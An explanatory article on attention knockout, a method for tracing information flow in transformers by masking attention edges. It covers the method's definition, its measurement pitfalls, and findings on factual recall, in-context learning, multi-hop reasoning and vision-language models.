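# Attention knockout: what blocking attention shows about information flow in transformers, and where it misleads

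## What is attention knockout?

Attention knockout is a method for tracing how information moves inside a transformer, the neural network design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of fragments, and a mechanism called attention lets each fragment draw on earlier ones. Researchers block some of these connections, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If the probability of the right answer drops sharply, the model needed the blocked connections. A small change is harder to interpret.

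Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) named the method and gave it its usual form in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They wanted to know how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Later work has applied the method to models that process images or speech, or that control robot arms.

### How information moves in a transformer

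A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. No layer overwrites what came before; each adds something to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

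$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum.

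In a standard transformer, attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions, and attention knockout relies on this. The MLP computes its update for a position from that position's vector alone, so what it adds at "Music" can depend on "Beats" only if attention has already moved information from "Beats" to "Music". If the final position predicts "Apple", any information it used from "Beats Music" came through attention in one or more layers.

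Attention runs in several parallel units per layer, called heads. In each head, every position produces three vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Call the position that does the attending the reading position, $r$, and the position it attends to the read position, $c$. The head multiplies the query at $r$ with the key at $c$ to get a score, and softmax turns the scores for all read positions into weights that sum to one:

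$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp\left(q_r \cdot k_c/\sqrt{d} + M_{rc}\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(q_r \cdot k_{c'}/\sqrt{d} + M_{rc'}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $r$. The queries and keys determine how much $r$ reads from each position, and the values determine what information it receives.

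The remaining term, $M$, is the mask. In a model that generates text from left to right, no position may attend to a later one, so $M_{rc}$ is minus infinity when $c$ comes after $r$ and zero otherwise. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight on later positions is zero.

An attention edge is the link through which one position gets information from another in one head of one layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 edges between each pair of positions. Information can also travel indirectly. The final position may get information from "Music" in a late layer, after "Music" has gotten information from "Beats" in an early one, so part of what reaches the final position from "Music" originally came from "Beats".

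### The definition

Knockout borrows the mask that the model already has. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ on the way from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

and leave everything else as it was. Suppose a reading position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three read positions. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Put minus infinity in the mask for the first, and the weights become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The reading position now gets exactly nothing from the blocked one, while softmax hands the freed weight to the others. (A close relative, value zeroing, keeps the weights and blanks the blocked position's value vector.)

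The terminology is inconsistent. Geva and colleagues call the reading position the "source" and the position it reads the "target". *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to models that answer questions about images, reverses the terms, so the target reads and the source holds the information. Most later work follows this usage, including *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech and sound. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses "source" and "destination". Arrows vary too. Some authors draw them in the direction the information flows, and others draw them from the reading position to the position it reads.

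The same confusion appears in published equations. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues swapped the two words but kept the order of the indices, so their printed equation stops image positions from attending to the question. The image comes first in the input, so the causal mask already blocks that attention and the equation would change nothing. Their prose and results show that they blocked the opposite direction. Geva and colleagues make a smaller error of the same kind in an inequality that places the attending position before the one it attends to. Neither error affects the findings, but anyone who reimplements the method from the equations should check which index is the row.

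### One experiment from start to finish

In the "Beats Music is owned by" example, the experimenter first runs the model without blocking any attention and records the probability it gives to "Apple". Experimenters usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong. Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept 1,209 that the largest version of GPT-2 (48 layers) completed correctly and 1,199 for GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues explain that if the answer was already wrong, nobody can say what a further change in it means. As a result, most knockout results describe how models succeed. *Back to the Question* (2026) is an exception. It studies errors that irrelevant extra images cause in a vision-language model, and blocks attention to try to correct them.

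In this example, the reading set is only the final position, "by", because the prediction forms there. The read set might be the tokens of "Beats Music", or all the other tokens, which together express the relation "is owned by".

Then the experimenter picks a layer window, a set of consecutive layers in which to block the same edges at once, and runs the model again with the altered mask. The prompt and the network's weights stay the same, but later layers receive a different residual stream, so their outputs can change too. The experimenter records the new probability of "Apple", moves the window up one layer and repeats the process.

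The result is a curve over the depth of the network for each read set. A dip at some depth means that the prediction depended on the final position reading those tokens around that depth. In Geva and colleagues' curves, the dip for the relation came earlier than the dip for the subject. The method requires no training, only many reruns. The GPT-2 curves take about 174,000 reruns, covering 1,209 prompts, 48 window positions and three read sets (the third is the final position itself).

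### What the experimenter has to choose

Blocking an edge in every head removes the whole connection between two positions at that layer. This can test whether the answer draws on the subject there, but testing the role of particular heads requires blocking the edge only in those heads. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models to choose between two people for a culturally specific job, such as presenting the Holi festival, or to answer that either would do. They looked for heads that link the cultural item, such as Holi, to the identity associated with it. They found two or three candidates per model and blocked only the edges from that identity to the item in those heads. The link weakened by 9 to 23 per cent across eight models, which suggests that these heads contribute to it but that most of it doesn't depend on the blocked edges.

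The width of the window matters at least as much. Blocking a single layer often does little because the same information can cross in the layer below or above, so Geva and colleagues block a range of layers. They also tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Their findings held across these widths, except that blocking the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference. Wider windows produced larger drops throughout, as expected when more edges are cut. But they also give less resolution, since a dip in a 21-layer window could come from almost anywhere in it.

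Their main settings, nine layers of 48 and five of 28, both cover a little under a fifth of the network. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor way to compare windows in models of different depths. Plots can also be misread, because Geva and colleagues index each window by its middle layer, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use its first. For a five-layer window, this shifts the same dip by two layers.

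Some experimenters start by blocking all layers instead of a window of them. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) do this in *VLA-Trace*, a study of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They first test whether a route matters at all, then go layer by layer to find out where it matters.

They also distinguish two stages that the "Apple" example does not. A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its output token by token. The distinction hardly matters when the answer is the very next token, because the model predicts it at the final prompt position, but it does matter for longer outputs. Blocking attention during prefill changes the representations computed at the prompt's positions, while blocking it during generation leaves those representations intact and only stops the new tokens from attending to them. For π0.5, one of the two robot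 models, two cuts that could both loosely be called "blocking attention to the image" had very different effects. Blocking attention between image and text during prefill lowered success on a set of spatial tasks from 98.5 to 77 per cent, while stopping the generated actions from attending to the image lowered it to zero.

Transformers usually cache the keys and values of positions they have already processed so that later tokens can read them. An experimenter who starts a knockout partway through a sequence can either keep these cached values or recompute them under the block. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi et al., 2026) keeps them in its main experiments. When a follow-up question is blocked from reading an image, the cache for earlier turns of the dialogue still holds any information those turns took from the image before the block. The knockout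 therefore tests whether the model needs to read the image again, and a model could pass while relying entirely on what it picked up earlier. Recomputing the earlier states under the block would be a stricter test, because it would remove that information too.

Settings vary so much that two "attention knockout" results may have little in common beyond setting attention scores to minus infinity. The table also includes *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), which covers puzzles with coloured grids.

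| Study | Layers blocked together | Output measure |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 9 (GPT-2) or 5 (GPT-J) | relative change in answer probability |
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | 9 | relative change in answer probability |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 5 | accuracy; word error rate for speech |
| Floro and Benedetto | chosen heads only | change in a log-probability ratio |
| Osaka and colleagues | all layers from a cutoff upwards, or all | loss of accuracy in percentage points |
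| Nishat and colleagues | 5 | relative change in log probability |
| *Back to the Question* | layers 9 to 17 | wrong answers repaired, right answers broken |

### Measuring the change

The most common measure is the relative change in the probability of the answer, $100 \times (p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability under the intact model and $p_2$ is the probability under the altered one. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as minus 50 per cent, and so does a fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

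This makes the number depend strongly on how confident the model was at the start. For example, a cut might lower the answer's logit by 2 and leave all other logits unchanged. An answer that began at a probability of 0.99 would end at 0.93, a relative change of minus 6 per cent, while one that began at 0.5 would end at 0.12, a change of minus 76 per cent. Measured by the logits, the disturbance inside the network is the same in both cases. The largest possible increase also depends on the starting probability. It is 11 per cent for an answer that starts at 0.9 and 4,900 per cent for one that starts at 0.02, so a few prompts with low starting probabilities can greatly change an average.

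The change in log probability also depends on the model's starting confidence. It equals the logarithm of $p_2/p_1$, so it too is compressed when the starting probability is near one. A logit drop of 2 lowers the log probability by about 0.06 from a start of 0.99 and by about 1.43 from a start of 0.5. Nishat and colleagues report the percentage change in the mean log probability per token of the correct output, relative to the unmodified run. They warn that this measure is in units of each model's own starting confidence, so sizes are not comparable across their three models. For the same logit drop of 2, the log probability grows more negative by about 616 per cent when the model starts at 0.99 and by about 207 per cent when it starts at 0.5. The relative change in log probability therefore makes confident models look fragile, while the relative change in probability makes them look robust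 on the same data.

Logit difference, the raw score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, works better here. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The difference between "Mary" and "John" averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, although the right name had an average probability of only 49 per cent because the rest went to other words. If a cut only raises the score of some third word, the probability of "Mary" falls but the logit difference doesn't change. Whether that is useful depends on the question, and researchers have to choose a sensible wrong answer for the comparison. Floro and Benedetto use a similar measure, which compares the log probability of "either" with that of the two named people together.

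Accuracy is the coarsest measure and the easiest to explain. It changes only when a cut flips an answer between right and wrong, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Back to the Question* therefore reports separately the share of wrong answers that a cut corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Small samples can also miss rare changes. If no answer changes in 100 independent examples, the exact 95 per cent interval that Osaka and colleagues use for such cases still includes true rates of change up to 3.6 per cent.

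### In what sense the result is causal

A large attention weight shows that a head attended strongly to a position, but not whether the output depended on it. Knockout tests for that dependence by intervening on one part of the computation, with the input and parameters held fixed, and comparing the outcomes with and without the change. Any difference must come from the intervention, which is more direct evidence than most claims about a neural network's internals have.

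But the claim is only that the model needed these edges, in these layers, on these prompts, with the rest of the network free to respond. Shi and colleagues put this well when they describe their results as "necessary under this defined intervention". A necessary route may carry only part of what the answer requires. A knockout also does not identify what travelled along the edge. Researchers need other tools for that, such as activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. Geva and colleagues say that their own method tests where critical information moves, while earlier patching methods test where it is located.

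Osaka and colleagues point out that unchanged accuracy after a knockout does not show that image information was absent or unused, because individual answers may still have changed and other pathways may have compensated.

A large drop could come from damage rather than lost information, because any cut disturbs the network's usual computation. Before attributing the drop to a particular route, experimenters need to show that comparable cuts elsewhere do little or no harm. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model picks among labelled options, pairs each knockout with blocks on other kinds of edges in the same layers. Floro and Benedetto repeated their cut in random heads from the same layers, 100 times for each of four models, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of cutting the heads they had identified. When they blocked the unrelated identity from reading the item, the link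 grew stronger by 5 to 6 per cent in those four models. In the robot study, stopping π0.5 from reading its instruction during generation lowered success by 1.3 points, while blocking the image lowered it by 95.9.

### Ablation, pruning and the origin of the name

Attention knockout is a form of ablation, in which researchers remove a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

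The differences matter because zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues note that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which zero ablation removes along with the information of interest. They found the results of zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar while removing the information about who gave what to whom. Wang and colleagues use "knockout" for the removal of whole heads at given positions, whereas attention knockout in Geva and colleagues' sense removes individual edges, so the head still runs and can attend to other positions.

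Removing heads is the older practice. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) turned off heads in trained models by multiplying their outputs by zero. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed singly, and removing half of those 8 improved the translations. About 20 per cent of that model's heads could be removed together without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply beyond that. Removing one component at a time can therefore understate how much a model depends on those components together.

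The practice of zeroing attention weights comes from a debate over whether those weights explain a model's predictions. In the late 2010s, many researchers used attention weights to show which parts of the input were important to a model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this by scrambling the attention weights of trained models, and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such changes separate the weights from the model that learned to produce them. They argued that finding unusual weights for one input at a time does not show that any trained model would produce them.

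Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a precursor of knockout. They worked with text classifiers that sort questions from the website Yahoo Answers by topic or reviews by rating. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Without rescaling, the vector for the document would shrink towards zero in a way it never did in training, and measurements on it might not represent the model's real behaviour. Knockout does the same rescaling automatically, because it sets scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Across four data sets, in 84 to 90 per cent of test documents, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the label. Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to documents that make the same point in several sentences, any one of which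 is enough to determine the label.

Geva and colleagues extended attention blocking from one attention layer in a classifier to windows of layers in a language model, where it could show at what depth attention matters as well as how much. They credit the idea to Wang and colleagues' work and to genetics, where researchers disable a gene and infer its function from what goes wrong in the organism.

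## What has it shown about how language models use their context?

The best-known knockout result is about how models recall facts. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" names a company, but the answer, "Apple", has to come from what the network learned in training. Geva and colleagues studied prompts like this in GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

Blocking attention from the final position to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest drops when the block was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and those drops came from blocks at earlier layers. So the relation seems to reach the final position before the subject does.

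Word order might have produced this pattern, so Geva and colleagues split the prompts by whether the subject came first. The subject's dip stayed at the same depth either way. Blocking the relation, however, did more damage across more layers when the relation came first. They attribute this to the first token, because blocking it usually hurts the prediction whatever word it happens to be. (Researchers call such a token an attention sink if it receives much attention while contributing little content.)

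When the first token was left readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 per cent to under 5. Both dips remained, but a good part of the reported drops depended on blocking attention to the first token.

They also blocked all the subject tokens except one. In GPT-2 the prediction usually survived if the final position could still read the last subject token ("Music" in this example). If that token was blocked, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent.

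### From two dips to a three-step account

Geva and colleagues used these results to build a three-step account of recall. Early layers add many associations with the company to the vector at "Music". Information about the relation then moves to the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers select the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple", and move it from "Music" to the final position. Knockout shows which positions the information moves between and in which layers, but most of the evidence about what happens at those positions comes from other methods.

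The evidence for the enrichment step comes from vocabulary projection, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it would predict. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the top 50 tokens for each subject and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. The average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had acted on them, scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2. The associations can be loose, as in the list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, which includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

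To find where the associations came from, they zeroed the output of ten consecutive sublayers at the last subject token. Zeroing early MLP sublayers cut the share by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30 per cent. This is zero ablation of whole sublayers, not attention knockout.

For the extraction step, they projected what each attention sublayer adds at the final position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the answer. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, against 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. At the subject position, the answer's average rank was about 1,000, so it was not already the top token there. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when they fed the attention sublayers subject vectors from early layers.

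The evidence is weakest for the idea that the attention heads themselves store the facts. Geva and colleagues looked for heads whose weight matrices, taken on their own, map a subject token to the answer. They found one for only 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J.

### Effects that do not add up

Geva and colleagues also measured the extraction rate under different knockouts. In these experiments, the non-subject tokens include the final position, which normally attends to itself as well as to earlier tokens.

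| What the final position cannot read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| all non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| only itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| non-subject tokens other than itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject causes a drop of 38 percentage points, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens causes a drop of 36.7. Together these add up to 74.7 points, although the largest possible drop is 68.2.

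The non-subject tokens allow a more direct check of whether effects add, because the table also lists their two parts separately. In GPT-2, blocking the final position from attending to itself causes a drop of 28.8 points, and blocking the remaining non-subject tokens causes a drop of 26.1. If the effects added, blocking both would cause a drop of 54.9 points, but the actual drop is 36.7. In GPT-J, the sum would be 62.3 points and the actual drop is 31.1.

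In GPT-2, a larger cut did less harm than a smaller one. Blocking everything except the last subject token and the final position leaves a rate of 44.4 per cent. Blocking only the non-subject tokens other than the final one leaves 42.1 per cent, although the larger cut includes all of those edges. This reversal may be noise, because the gap is only about 28 prompts, the table gives no margins of error, and in GPT-J the larger cut does clearly more harm. But it could also be real, because softmax redistributes the freed weight among the positions that remain readable, and after the larger cut those are only the two that seem to matter most.

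Either way, each drop measures the effect of one knockout with every other edge intact, so the drops can't be read as shares, as if the subject supplied 60 per cent of an answer and the relation the rest.

### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, so the account needed testing on newer models. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the experiment on three sizes of GPT-2, three variants of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Mistral, another family of open models. Blocking attention to the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer in every model. Nearly all of them also depended heavily on the first token.

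The same study covers Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token. Mamba's computation can be rewritten as a grid of weights between positions, so Endy and colleagues set entries in that grid to zero. The subject's dip appeared in Mamba too. However, the Mamba models depended on the relation only in later layers, while GPT-2 depended on it most in the very early ones.

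In Mamba-1, stopping the last token from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had started. This result remains unexplained. Removing information seems unlikely to do that for almost every prompt, which suggests that the cut disturbed something other than the flow of facts.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, ran the knockout on Llama-3.2-3B in English and five other languages, with six-layer windows. They marked the relation words by hand instead of counting every non-subject token as part of the relation. Blocking attention to either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was much the same in English as in the other languages. These results confirm both routes but give little support to the idea that they operate at clearly separate depths.

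The enrichment step may differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, zeroed five consecutive sublayers at a time at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, early MLPs mattered most, as expected. In one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more.

Choe and colleagues' evidence is somewhat mixed. In an earlier test they added noise to the subject, restored the clean internal state at one point, and then put the noisy output back in only the attention sublayers. This made little difference for the Qwen-based models, even though other measurements had suggested those sublayers mattered. They concluded that the test did not suppress attention enough and switched to zeroing. They may be right, but zeroing also disturbs a network more than putting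 back noisy output does.

### When the prompt contains the answer

To complete a CounterFact prompt, the model must recall the answer from memory. If a user writes "My dog's name is Pepper" and later asks for the name, the model can read it from the context. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested facts of this second kind and found that the model reads the value from the position where the prompt states it, and that the subject's position holds no copy. In Geva and colleagues' account, by contrast, the model assembles the useful information at the subject's position.

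*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) removes individual attention pathways to study how models copy names from the prompt. Two groups of layers in the second half of the network were necessary and sufficient for extracting the name. The words around a name usually did not store it, but blocking those words from attending to the name made later tokens worse at copying it.

That second finding complicates the usual interpretation of a knockout, because blocking a position's attention can damage the answer even when that position never held the answer or passed it on. Perhaps the surrounding words help later tokens locate the name.

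Attention knockout is harder to apply to newer model designs. The Qwen3.5 models in Jumle's main study alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a running state. Masking only the ordinary layers would still let information from earlier tokens pass through the linear ones.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt might show one film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review ending in "Sentiment:". Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that information from each example moves to its label word in early layers, then from the label words to the final position in later layers.

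To test whether label words gather information from earlier tokens, the researchers blocked those words from reading any earlier token in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used 1,000 test inputs and four tasks: sorting reviews by sentiment, questions by type, news by topic and dialogue by emotion. Blocking the first five layers changed the output substantially. Blocking the last five made almost no difference, and neither did blocking randomly chosen non-label words instead.

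The intervention differs slightly from standard knockout because Wang, Li and colleagues set the attention weights themselves to zero and mention no rescaling. A blocked label word therefore receives a weaker attention signal overall, whereas under standard knockout all its attention weight would go to itself. The weaker signal alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the randomly chosen words received the same treatment.

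They measured how much the output changed, whether or not it was correct, and looked at the five most likely next words as well as the label. For one news item, the most likely label was "World" with and without the block, but the five most likely words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model was largely no longer doing the task, and comparing only the labels would have missed this.

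The evidence that the final position then reads from the label words is more indirect, because it is only a correlation. In deep layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A compression experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues gives better support. They discarded the examples and kept only the stored internal states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8 to 55.6 per cent, though GPT-2 XL's fell from 51.9 to 45.0. When the states of random words replaced those of the label words, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 31.5 per cent. However, the best of 20 random sets, selected for how well it preserved the original outputs, reached 52.3 per cent, so other words evidently hold much of the same information.

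These models were weak for the purpose. GPT-2 XL got only 15.4 per cent right on the four-class emotion task. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the blocking on LLaMA-33B, a larger model from 2023, with the sentiment labels replaced by "A" and "B". The model reached 83 per cent accuracy with eight examples per class, and isolating the labels again did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Their tests do not show whether the pattern holds in current models.

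### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song.

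Biran and colleagues concluded that early layers identify Lennon at the token "Imagine", middle layers then carry information about him to the final position, and later layers find his spouse. They used knockout to test the middle stage, blocking the final position from reading "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They counted a positive result if any window made the model stop giving the right answer.

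They detected the transfer with at least one of three tests, this one and two others, in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions. The other two look for Lennon in vectors at the final position or in the updates to that position. They pooled the results of all three, so the contribution of knockout is unknown. For questions the model got wrong, they counted any change in the generated text as detection, which is a much weaker standard because almost any disturbance might change the wording.

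The evidence that intermediate answers appear before final ones comes mainly from Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a different prompt and has the model describe it. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, intermediate answers such as Lennon first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and final answers at layer 16.9.

If the first fact arrives too late, the remaining layers may not store the information needed to find the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers between them again. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the questions where the model gave each fact correctly when asked separately but failed to combine them. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes could be luck.

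Later work disputes the strict sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that the final answer can often be decoded at the last token at least as early as the intermediate answers can be decoded at the subject. This became more common as the number of steps grew, and on four-step questions in Llama 3 it happened even when the final answer was compared with the first intermediate answer. Decoding an answer does not prove that the model uses it at that point, but the same objection applies to the decoding evidence for the original sequence. The evidence that information moves to the final position is stronger than the evidence that the model finishes one step before it starts the next.

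### Reasoning text

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so most of their context is their own output. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used knockout to find which sentences in such a chain depend on which earlier ones. They studied 20 solutions by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

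For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer, while keeping the wording of the solution fixed. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and averaged the results over each later sentence.

Blocking attention to sentence 12 leaves the words of sentences 13 to 42 unchanged, but it changes the model's internal states at those sentences, and those changes can affect sentence 43. The method therefore only partly isolates direct effects between sentences, though Bogdan and colleagues describe it as isolating them.

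Bogdan and colleagues checked these results against a method that doesn't block attention. They had the model rewrite the solution from a given point many times, and measured how much a later sentence's chance of appearing depended on the earlier one. The two methods' results were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 solutions. The average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues call this substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and the rewriting is noisy. Still, at a correlation of 0.20 the methods disagree a great deal about which links matter most, and a researcher who relied on knockout alone could easily pick the wrong ones.

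The method looks more convincing on a single example, in which a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first answers 20, then in sentence 12 proposes checking this by converting the number, which gives 19. The model points out the conflict in sentences 43 and 44, returns to it in sentence 65 and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count. Knockout found strong links from sentence 12 to 43, from 43 to 65 and from 12 to 66, as a reader would expect from the argument. But this is only one solution, and readers can find plausible explanations for many patterns of links.

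The rewriting method and attention patterns are the basis for the paper's more general finding that sentences which make plans or reconsider earlier steps have more influence than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues repeated those analyses, but not the knockout, on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They also acknowledge that blocking a whole sentence gives the model input unlike anything it normally encounters, so some of the measured change may come from the unusual input rather than the missing sentence.

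## By which routes do image and sound reach the answer?

Knockout is especially suited to models that take images or sound, because their input comes in separate blocks. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter network converts these vectors into image tokens, which enter the language model ahead of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several of these studies use, receives 576 of them. All the visual information enters the language model in that one block, so a few cuts in attention can close a whole route.

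Information in the image tokens has two obvious routes to the answer. On the direct route, the final position attends to the image tokens. On the mediated route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the final position then attends to the question tokens. Blocking the final position from the image closes the direct route, and blocking the question from the image closes the mediated one. Blocking the final position from the question also closes the mediated route, but it hides the question from that position, so the answer should get worse even if the question tokens carried no information from the image.

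### Evidence for each route

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked all three routes in four LLaVA models, using questions about photographs from the GQA data set. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question from attending to the image in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60 per cent, averaged over six types of question. A second drop of about 21 per cent appeared around layer 10 for four of the six types. Stopping the final position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent, in the middle layers. Stopping it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on questions like "In which part of the image is the dog?" They concluded that the image reaches the answer through the question.

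They also separated the patches showing the objects mentioned in the question from the other patches. The other patches accounted for most of the early dip, and the object patches for most of the later one. They interpret this to mean that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene and then the relevant details.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, concluded instead that LLaVA-1.5-7B extracts information about an object directly from the image tokens. They used 100 hand-picked images with questions such as "What is on the bed?", and blocked the final position from attending to the tokens that show the object and their immediate neighbours. Blocking this attention in ten middle-to-late layers left 82 per cent of the model's performance, and blocking it in all layers left 67 per cent.

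But two thirds of the performance remained, and they never blocked the question tokens from attending to the image. In another experiment, they replaced the object tokens and their neighbours with an average token, so that no position could get the object from them, and 87 per cent of the right answers became wrong. When they blocked only the final position from attending to those tokens, about 33 per cent did. Much of the information presumably reached the answer indirectly, through the question or other image tokens.

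A third possibility is that the model gathers the image's information into a few of the image tokens. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing rather than knockout. Causal tracing restores clean internal states in a run on a damaged input. They found that early MLP and attention layers mattered most in LLaVA, and that a small, consistent subset of image tokens passed the visual information to these layers. Neo and colleagues tested one version of this possibility by blocking the last row of image tokens from reading the rest of the image, and performance didn't change at all. That rules out a summary that the language model builds in that row, but the image encoder could have put one there beforehand.

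Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found evidence for both main routes. They had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs with and without blocked attention, then used a language model to compare the objects named in the two sets of descriptions. A perfect match would score 1, but noise in the comparison limits scores to about 0.8. Blocking attention from the generated words to the image in every layer gave a score of 0.4. The descriptions still named the main objects but lost details, such as the bagel under a pigeon's feet.

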